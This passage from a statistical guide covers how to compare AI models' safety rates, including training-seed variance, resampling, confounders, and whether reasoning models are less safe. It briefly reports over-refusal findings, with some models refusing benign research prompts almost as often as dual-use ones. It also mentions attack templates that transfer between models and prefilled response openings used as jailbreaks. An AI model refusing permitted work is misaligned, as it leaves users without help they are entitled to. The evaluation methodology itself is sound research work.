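Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance in overall failure rates to the data recipe (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the pretraining run (16% to 59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11% to 37%). These shares are uncertain, but the estimates for the pretraining run and the seed, both chance differences in training, add up to about half of the variation between models.

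### One run on each side

Estimating a recipe's failure rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Differences between base models contributed a standard deviation of about 2.7 points, post-training seeds about 2.1, and randomness in the sampled answers only 0.15. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them in the wrong order 23.4% of the time, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. Using three base models per recipe lowered the standard error to 1.99 points, and reducing it to one point would take about 12.

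For a pair with one independent run on each side, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 3.44 = 4.9 points, so the margin of error is about ±9.5 points even with unlimited prompts. The table below adds the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, assuming that the difference between the two sides has a standard deviation of 40 points from one prompt to the next:

| Independent runs on each side | 300 prompts | 3,000 prompts | 30,000 prompts |
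|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±10.6 points | ±9.6 | ±9.5 |
| 3 | ±7.1 | ±5.7 | ±5.5 |
| 12 | ±5.3 | ±3.1 | ±2.8 |

Going from 300 prompts to 30,000 with one run improves the result less than training two more models on each side.

Training both models from the same parent also reduces the margin, because they then share a pretraining run and only the post-training seeds vary. The margin falls to 1.96 × √2 × 2.1, or about ±5.8 points. The result then describes that parent, though, and reasoning training might affect another parent differently.

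These margins are only a rough guide for other experiments. The models have 1 billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues otherwise tested only smaller ones. Nearly all the models had the same post-training, which didn't include reinforcement learning. The judge also missed many refusals, putting the average failure rate at 52.8% when an audit of its labels suggested 27.8%. Rates near 50% have more room to vary than rates near 4%, so two frontier models that seldom fail would probably differ by fewer percentage points. The correlations are more reliable, because the same pattern appeared with a second judge and with human labels on four models.

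There is some evidence of variation between seeds in larger models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained three versions of Qwen3-8B with two seeds each. At matching stages of training, the two seeds differed by up to 2.3 points in unsafe rate and 8 points in over-refusal on one test. A researcher who used only one seed could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the training data.

Mathematics scores can vary even more. In *Projected Distillation* (2026), three training runs of one method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the same test. Wang found that seeds mattered more than chance would predict on one benchmark and less on another. Researchers therefore need to measure the variation for their own recipe, for example by training the model without the feature several times. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) calls such reruns the control condition because they show how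 much the score varies when nobody has changed anything.

Some comparisons don't need more training runs. A customer choosing between two released models will get those exact weights, so it doesn't matter how another training run might have turned out. The same is true for a company deciding whether to turn off thinking in a model it already uses.

Chang and colleagues found that the attack template that worked best on one model was still the best in 67% of cases after a new post-training seed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. If an evaluator searches for jailbreaks that work on model B and then tries them on model A, A will tend to look safer because the evaluator chose prompts that exploit B's particular weaknesses. The prompts should come from a source that favors neither model, or from an equally long search on each.

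### Resampling prompts, runs and families

The bootstrap is a way to compute an interval without a special formula. A program draws prompts at random from the test, allowing repeats, until it has as many as the original. It recalculates the difference, repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results. This shows how much the difference depends on the choice of prompts, but the program can resample other things too:

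| Claim | What to resample |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint B is less safe than checkpoint A | Prompts |
| This recipe for reasoning training makes this parent less safe | Prompts and training runs |
| Reasoning models are generally less safe than chat models | Prompts, training runs and model families |

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for the second row. The team pretrained 25 copies of BERT, an older language model from Google, and proposed drawing both runs and prompts at random in every resample. If each model with the feature shares a parent with one model without it, the program draws the two as a pair, which keeps the advantage of pairing.

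With one run on each side, every resample contains the same two models, and the interval is as narrow as if training involved no chance at all. Three runs are better but still few. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two branches of one pretraining run that differed only in their final stretch of text. After the same preference training, the branch that ended with web text lost 18.2 points of refusal, and the branch that ended with safety text lost 10.5. The difference of 7.7 points had a standard deviation of 3.4 over three seeds. Allowing for the small number of seeds, the 95% interval is:

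7.7 ± 4.30 × 3.4/√3 = −0.7 to 16.1 points

The multiplier is 4.30 instead of 1.96 because three seeds give a poor estimate of the spread. A fourth seed would lower it to 3.18. If the average and spread stayed the same, the interval would then be 2.3 to 13.1, which excludes zero.

The 18-model study shows how much the level of resampling matters. Resampling prompts gave intervals that excluded zero for four of its five pairs. But a Wilcoxon signed-rank test that treated each family as one observation gave p-values between 0.44 and 0.63 in the three runs.

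The Wilcoxon test ranks the five differences by size, ignoring their signs. With averages over three runs, the differences that favor reasoning (QwQ and DeepSeek) have ranks 1 and 3, and those against it have ranks 2, 4 and 5. The smaller rank total is 4. Of the 32 equally likely ways to assign plus and minus signs to five ranks, 7 give a positive total of 4 or less, so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 7/32 = 0.44.

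Even if reasoning had looked worse in all five families, the p-value would have been 2/32 = 0.0625. With only five families, the test could not have reached the usual 5% threshold, so missing it is little evidence either way. An interval is more informative. The average difference is −0.10, with a 95% interval of about −0.36 to +0.16, so the effect could plausibly be anything from a large harm to a moderate benefit. More prompts would hardly narrow the interval, because most of the variation is between families.

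### Many comparisons and fixed predictions

A researcher who makes five independent comparisons, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, has a 23% chance of at least one. The 17 models in the study's main ranking form 136 pairs, so comparing them all would produce about seven false alarms if the models were equally safe.

Holm's correction limits the risk of getting any false alarms across several comparisons. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. A less strict method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies either correction to every pair of models, including pairs a researcher might prefer not to report.

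The 18-model study did not correct for multiple comparisons because its main claim concerned the pattern across families. A correction would have made little difference to the five pairs. Of the four significant pairs, Gemini has the largest p-value, about 0.0003 judging from its interval, which is below the 0.025 threshold Holm's method would apply to it.

Comparisons are difficult to count when a researcher tries several judges, prompt sets and scores but reports only some of them. Researchers can prevent this by writing down the main comparison, the score and the rule for missing answers before the test. Before their experiment, Chang and colleagues fixed each prediction and how they would interpret it, and they labeled later analyses as exploratory. They also reported where they departed from the plan, so readers can judge whether the departures were reasonable. For example, a small trial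 run of their pretraining setup was supposed to match the original within 1% but missed by up to 4.7%. They went ahead with the larger runs partly because of checks they devised afterwards.

### Showing that an effect is small

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that a feature is harmless, since a test with only 20 prompts would almost always give a p-value that high. To show that an effect is small, the researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval because it consists of two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin.

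For QwQ and Qwen 2.5, the difference in calibration was +0.03, and the published figures imply a 90% interval of about −0.02 to +0.08. The models are equivalent in calibration if differences up to 0.10 don't matter, but the interval extends past 0.05, so it doesn't establish equivalence within that smaller margin. The researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the result, because afterward it is easy to pick one that gives the desired conclusion.

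Showing that two models have nearly the same unsafe rate can take far more prompts than showing that their rates differ. Suppose both models have an unsafe rate of 4%, and the researcher wants an 80% chance of showing that the rates differ by less than one percentage point. An unpaired test needs about 6,600 prompts per model, over ten times as many as it needs to detect a difference between 3.9% and 7.6%.

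The researcher can also test the procedure by comparing two sets of answers from the same model, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does. The true difference is zero, so if more than about 5% of such comparisons are significant, the intervals are too narrow. Comparing two models trained separately with the same recipe shows whether the intervals also account for the randomness of training.

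## Drawing conclusions when no clean pair exists

More prompts and training runs reduce random error but don't remove confounders. An outside evaluator who can't train models, and whose models have no thinking toggle, may only be able to compare released models that differ in several ways. Epidemiologists and economists have methods for this situation. Each method replaces the missing experiment with an assumption, so the evaluator has to judge how plausible that assumption is.

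### The two branches of Olmo 3

Olmo 3 is close to the best case an outsider can hope for, because its developers published the data, code and intermediate checkpoints for both the Think and Instruct branches. Latif and colleagues tested the 7B checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and after reinforcement learning. Their unsafe rates for final answers were:

| Stage | SORRY-Bench, Think | SORRY-Bench, Instruct | Gap | AILuminate, Think | AILuminate, Instruct | Gap |
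|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 39.0% | 0 | 35.4% | 35.4% | 0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 3.0% | 5.9 | 13.8% | 4.8% | 9.0 |
| Preference training | 12.2% | 5.3% | 6.9 | 18.2% | 8.9% | 9.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 3.9% | 3.7 | 15.3% | 9.8% | 5.5 |

Think was less safe than Instruct at every stage after the base model, but the two branches differ in more than reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues report that Think's fine-tuning data included about 90,000 safety prompts, with answers by DeepSeek R1. Instruct had extra training in calling functions, and its preference data encouraged short answers. Reinforcement learning used 104,869 prompts for Think and 171,950 for Instruct, mixed in different proportions.

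Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model rather than directly from their shared base model. The 5.9-point gap at that stage therefore probably comes from improvement during Instruct's additional fine-tuning rather than damage from Think's reasoning data.

### Difference in differences

An economist studying a higher minimum wage might compare the change in employment in the state that raised it with the change in a neighboring state that didn't. Subtracting one change from the other removes any fixed difference between the states. The same calculation for Think and Instruct, from supervised fine-tuning to the end of reinforcement learning, gives:

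SORRY-Bench: (7.6 − 8.9) − (3.9 − 3.0) = −1.3 − 0.9 = −2.2

AILuminate: (15.3 − 13.8) − (9.8 − 4.8) = 1.5 − 5.0 = −3.5

On this reading, the reasoning in Think's later training made the model 2.2 or 3.5 points safer, though it is still less safe than Instruct. The calculation assumes parallel change, meaning that without reasoning in those later stages, Think's unsafe rate would have changed by as many points as Instruct's did.

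That is hard to believe here. Economists start from a time before either state has changed its law, but Think had already learned to reason during supervised fine-tuning. Subtracting the gap at that stage also subtracts any harm that the first round of reasoning training did. The choice of starting point even determines the sign:

| Starting point | Estimate on SORRY-Bench | Estimate on AILuminate |
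|---|---|---|
| Base model | +3.7 | +5.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −2.2 | −3.5 |
| After preference training | −3.2 | −3.8 |

Starting from the base model avoids this problem, but both branches have the same rate at that point. The method therefore returns only the final gap between them, with all its confounders.

What counts as "parallel" also depends on the scale. Instruct's AILuminate rate rose by 5.0 points, doubling it. Think's rate would have reached 18.8% if it had risen by the same number of points, or 28.2% if it had risen in the same proportion. Its actual rate was 15.3%, so the estimate is −3.5 points on the first scale and about −13 points on the second, and the data give no reason to prefer either scale.

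The SORRY-Bench estimate may also be noise. When Latif and colleagues reran the fine-tuned Instruct checkpoint at the same settings, they got 3.9% instead of 3.0%, which would shrink the estimate from −2.2 to −1.3.

An evaluator should use this method only if each model has at least two checkpoints from before the feature's training began, so that the evaluator can check whether the models were already changing in parallel. If a reasonable change of starting point or scale reverses the sign of the result, the evaluator should report only the plain gap between the models.

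### Behavior the feature should not change

A negative control is an outcome that the feature shouldn't affect but the confounders might. If people who got a flu vaccine also had fewer car accidents, they were probably more careful to begin with, and that might explain some of the vaccine's apparent effect on flu.

For reasoning, a possible negative control is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, such as a word limit. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B scored 86.5% with thinking on and 87.5% with it off, so reasoning hardly seems to affect the score. PopQA, a test of obscure facts, would be a poor choice even though it may look like a test of pure memory, because Qwen3-32B scored 30.7% with thinking on and 25.9% with it off.

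Over the same stages as before, Think's IFEval score rose from 77.9% to 88.2%, and Instruct's rose from 81.7% to 85.6%:

(88.2 − 77.9) − (85.6 − 81.7) = 10.3 − 3.9 = +6.4

If parallel change held, this would mean reasoning improved instruction-following by 6.4 points. A simpler explanation is that prompts about following precise instructions made up a larger share of Think's reinforcement learning (29%) than of Instruct's (22%). Parallel change probably fails for IFEval, so there is little reason to trust it for unsafe rates.

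This check isn't conclusive. The Qwen3 scores show only that *using* reasoning has little effect on IFEval, and *training* a model to reason could still improve its score. A passed check would also be weaker evidence than a failed one, because a developer can change a model's refusals without affecting how it handles word limits. The best negative control for a safety comparison is an outcome that refusal training would affect but the feature wouldn't, which is hard to find. If the control differs between the models as much as the unsafe rate does, the evaluator shouldn't attribute the safety gap to the feature.

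### How strong would a confounder have to be?

A sensitivity analysis asks how large a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. The final SORRY-Bench rates give a risk ratio of 7.6 / 3.9 = 1.95, so Think gave unsafe answers almost twice as often as Instruct. In 2017 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and the statistician Peng Ding proposed summarizing such a result with the E-value:

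E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.95 + √(1.95 × 0.95) ≈ 3.3

The usual reading is that a confounder could explain the result only if it were at least 3.3 times as common on one side as on the other and also multiplied the risk by at least 3.3. If either number is lower, the other must be higher. This condition is often hard to meet in a study of thousands of people. For example, smoking may be more common among coffee drinkers, but many coffee drinkers don't smoke.

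With two models, the usual reading fails. Write s for how many times as common the confounder is on the Think side, and d for how many times it multiplies the unsafe rate. The largest risk ratio that it can produce by itself is:

s × d / (s + d − 1)

With s and d both at 3.3, this comes to 1.95. But Instruct trained on preference data favoring short answers, and Think did not. Such a difference in recipe separates the two branches completely, so s is infinite and the formula reduces to d. The confounder then only has to double the unsafe rate, instead of more than tripling it.

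Given chance variation, an even weaker confounder could explain the difference. The published p-value implies that Think alone failed on 25 SORRY-Bench prompts and Instruct alone failed on 9. From these counts, the 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.2 to 3.1. At the lower end, a confounder that raised the unsafe rate by a fifth would be enough.

Ordinary differences in post-training can easily be that large. Instruct's own AILuminate rate doubled between supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning, although Instruct answers without a trace throughout. The length of a training run can matter nearly as much. Ettinger and colleagues extended the reinforcement learning of the 32B Think model from 750 steps to 2,300, and its score on their safety tests rose from 68.8 to 83.6 out of 100. The shortfall from a perfect score almost halved, even though the prompts had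 no safety category. (Some of the general chat prompts may still have concerned safety.)

An E-value is more useful when each side has many models from many developers, because a confounder is then less likely to separate the sides completely. For a single pair, the evaluator should compare the plain risk ratio with the effects of known training differences. If one of those differences has changed unsafe rates by a similar or larger ratio elsewhere, the comparison can't show that the feature had any effect.

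### Bounds instead of one number

The same reasoning can produce a range of possible effects. Suppose the other differences between the branches multiplied or divided Think's unsafe rate by at most k. Without them, its rate would lie between 7.6 / k and 7.6 × k, and subtracting Instruct's 3.9% gives the range for the effect of reasoning:

| Largest effect of the other differences (k) | Think's rate without them | Effect of reasoning |
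|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 7.6% | +3.7 points |
| 1.2 | 6.3% to 9.1% | +2.4 to +5.2 |
| 1.5 | 5.1% to 11.4% | +1.2 to +7.5 |
| 2 | 3.8% to 15.2% | −0.1 to +11.3 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −3.9 to +96.1 |

People who attribute the whole gap to reasoning are making the first row's assumption, often without noticing. The last row requires no assumption, but its range is almost uninformative. Because the conclusion depends on k, the evaluator should choose it from evidence about similar training changes, before seeing which values give an interesting answer. Instruct's AILuminate rate doubled, which suggests a k of at least 2, and at those values the range includes zero.

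These ranges don't include chance variation between prompts or training runs, which would widen them. A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. For instance, a company that would accept an increase of up to 15 points doesn't need a more precise answer. If the range includes both effects that would change the decision and effects that wouldn't, the evaluator needs better data, because further analysis of the same pair won't narrow the range.

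### Many models instead of two

With many released models, an evaluator can try to adjust for their differences. A regression might fit this equation:

unsafe rate = a + b × reasoning + c × size + d × release date + error

Here "reasoning" is 1 for reasoning models and 0 for the rest, and b estimates the difference in unsafe rate between the two groups at the same size and date. Matching instead pairs each reasoning model with a non-reasoning model of similar size and date, then averages the differences in unsafe rate. Both methods assume that the evaluator has measured every important confounder. Size and date are easy to look up, but developers seldom publish how much refusal training they did.

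Even with good measurements, there are few models to compare, and many are related. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, a large study for the field, but at least 18 of the models descend from Alibaba's Qwen models. A change in Alibaba's refusal training could affect several of them at once, so they provide much less information than 18 unrelated models would.

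The models also show a lack of overlap, meaning that some kinds of reasoning model have no comparable non-reasoning model. By the study's own dates:

| Type of model | Models | Families released |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models without reasoning | 8 | September 2023 to March 2025 |
| Models distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 5 | January to May 2025 |
| Models with both thinking modes | 10 | April to September 2025 |
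| Separate thinking and instruct versions | 3 of each | July to December 2025 |

The other three models are parents of distilled ones. Apart from the distilled models, every reasoning model is newer than all eight ordinary chat models. This makes it hard to determine from a regression whether newer models are safer because they reason or because developers have improved their refusal training. The regression will still produce a value for b, but that value will depend on a guess about how an ordinary chat model from late 2025 would have behaved.

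Refusal training could well explain a large difference. Mistral's December 2025 instruct model had an average attack success rate 40.2% lower than the company's older 7B model, and neither is a reasoning model.

Matching makes the problem easier to see. Excluding the distilled models and requiring similar release dates leaves the evaluator with little besides the three pairs of thinking and instruct versions. The models in each of these released pairs had separate post-training, so the evaluator still has the original problem, but with three pairs instead of one.

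General capability is also hard to adjust for. Ren, Basart and colleagues argued in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability and training compute. A developer with a larger budget may produce a model that reasons, is more capable and scores better on safety tests. The regression should then adjust for capability as a confounder. But capability is also partly a mediator, because reasoning raises it, so adjusting for it can remove some of the effect of reasoning. The evaluator can run the regression with and without capability, but the true effect need not lie between the two estimates.

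Regression and matching are worth attempting when reasoning and non-reasoning models both exist at each size and date and come from several unrelated developers. If leaving out one family reverses the sign of the estimated effect, or if most reasoning models have no match, the evaluator should describe the models separately and not report an overall effect.

### A ranking that credits reasoning

Li and colleagues used a ranking rather than a regression. They ordered the 32 models by attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that got an unsafe response. The three safest were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. All three are reasoning models, and they conclude that this "substantiates the significant advantage of integrated reasoning and self-reflection mechanisms".

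The ranking doesn't support that conclusion. The three models come from only two developers, whose refusal training could explain their scores. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B and the models distilled from DeepSeek R1 also reason, but their families are among the three most vulnerable. Two more reasoning models, GLM-4.5-Air and openPangu-Embedded-7B, did worse than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is over a year older and doesn't reason. Li and colleagues say that the models' safety data and training methods are not directly comparable, although they are discussing model architecture, not reasoning.

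The ranking uses each model's worst result across several attacks on each test set, averaged over the five sets. The most effective attack was usually to write the opening words of the model's response for it. Reasoning often helped a model recover from such an opening, so ranking by worst results favors reasoning. This advantage is real for services that let users write the start of a response, but most users don't attack a model this way.

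Without planted openings, the study's own comparison of thinking modes mostly points the other way. These are the unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench, including its disguised requests:

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on, answer only | Thinking on, trace or answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
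| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either its trace or its answer is unsafe, which gives an average increase of 7.0 points. Counting only answers reduces the increase to 1.5 points. They note that their judge sometimes flags traces that merely discuss a harmful request before refusing it, so the smaller figure is probably fairer.

Another objection is that attack success doesn't measure over-refusal. One of the study's test sets, XSTest, includes 250 harmless prompts, but the study doesn't report how often the models refused them. This could matter especially for the winner, because Ri and colleagues found that thinking made GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse in general.

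*RefusalBench* (2026) shows how a one-sided measure can mislead. It tested models on biological research prompts and calculated Youden's J, here the refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus the rate on benign ones. Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of all prompts, which makes it look safe, but its J was only 0.038 because it refused both kinds almost equally often. J fell from 0.667 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.234 for Opus 4.7, entirely because the newer model refused more benign prompts. Until someone measures over-refusal for Li and colleagues' 32 models, nobody can tell how much of the ranking reflects good judgment rather than general caution.

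### Agreement between designs

When no single design is clean, an evaluator can use several designs with different weaknesses and check whether their results agree. If they do, and no shared flaw could explain the agreement, the conclusion is more believable than it would be from any one comparison.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) also compares models with reasoning on and off, using Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. Turning on reasoning changed its main refusal measure by at most 1.5 points, with no consistent effect across models. The way Qwen3-32B refused changed more. With reasoning on, it gave fewer bare refusals (8.9% of its refusals, down from 18.3%) and more ethical explanations.

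| Comparison | Difference on the reasoning side | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct (Latif and colleagues) | +3.7 and +5.6 points unsafe | Different training data |
| Qwen3 thinking on and off (Latif and colleagues) | +1.7 to +9.1 points unsafe | Same judge and prompts as the Olmo 3 test |
| Four models, thinking on and off (Li and colleagues) | −5.8 to +6.3 points unsafe, answers only | No measure of over-refusal |
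| Four models, thinking on and off (*You Shouldn't Have Asked*) | At most 1.5 points in refusals, either way | Refusals are not the same as harmful help |
| Mathematics and copying (Yan and colleagues) | +3.3 to +10.9 points unsafe | Limited fine-tuning, one kind of control |

The first two rows agree, but they are not independent because Claude Haiku judged both. If it tends to flag long or detailed answers, it could have raised the reasoning side's rate each time. Li and colleagues used a different judge and still found increases for all three Qwen3 models. The increase for Qwen3-8B was 2.7 points, close to the 1.7 points Latif and colleagues found. The small change in refusals is consistent with these figures. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that thinking makes Qwen3-8B slightly more likely to give harmful help.

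The case doesn't extend to reasoning models in general. GLM-4.5-Air became 5.8 points safer with thinking on. The rows also mix effects of use (the thinking toggles), an effect of training (Yan and colleagues) and a difference between releases (Olmo 3), so their average wouldn't measure any one of these.

Before counting two results as agreement, the evaluator should check that they estimate the same effect and record whether each design's likely errors would make the estimate too high or too low. Agreement is most convincing when those errors run in opposite directions. If every available design would exaggerate the harm, five results showing harm are hardly better evidence than one, and the evaluator should look for a different design before adding more.
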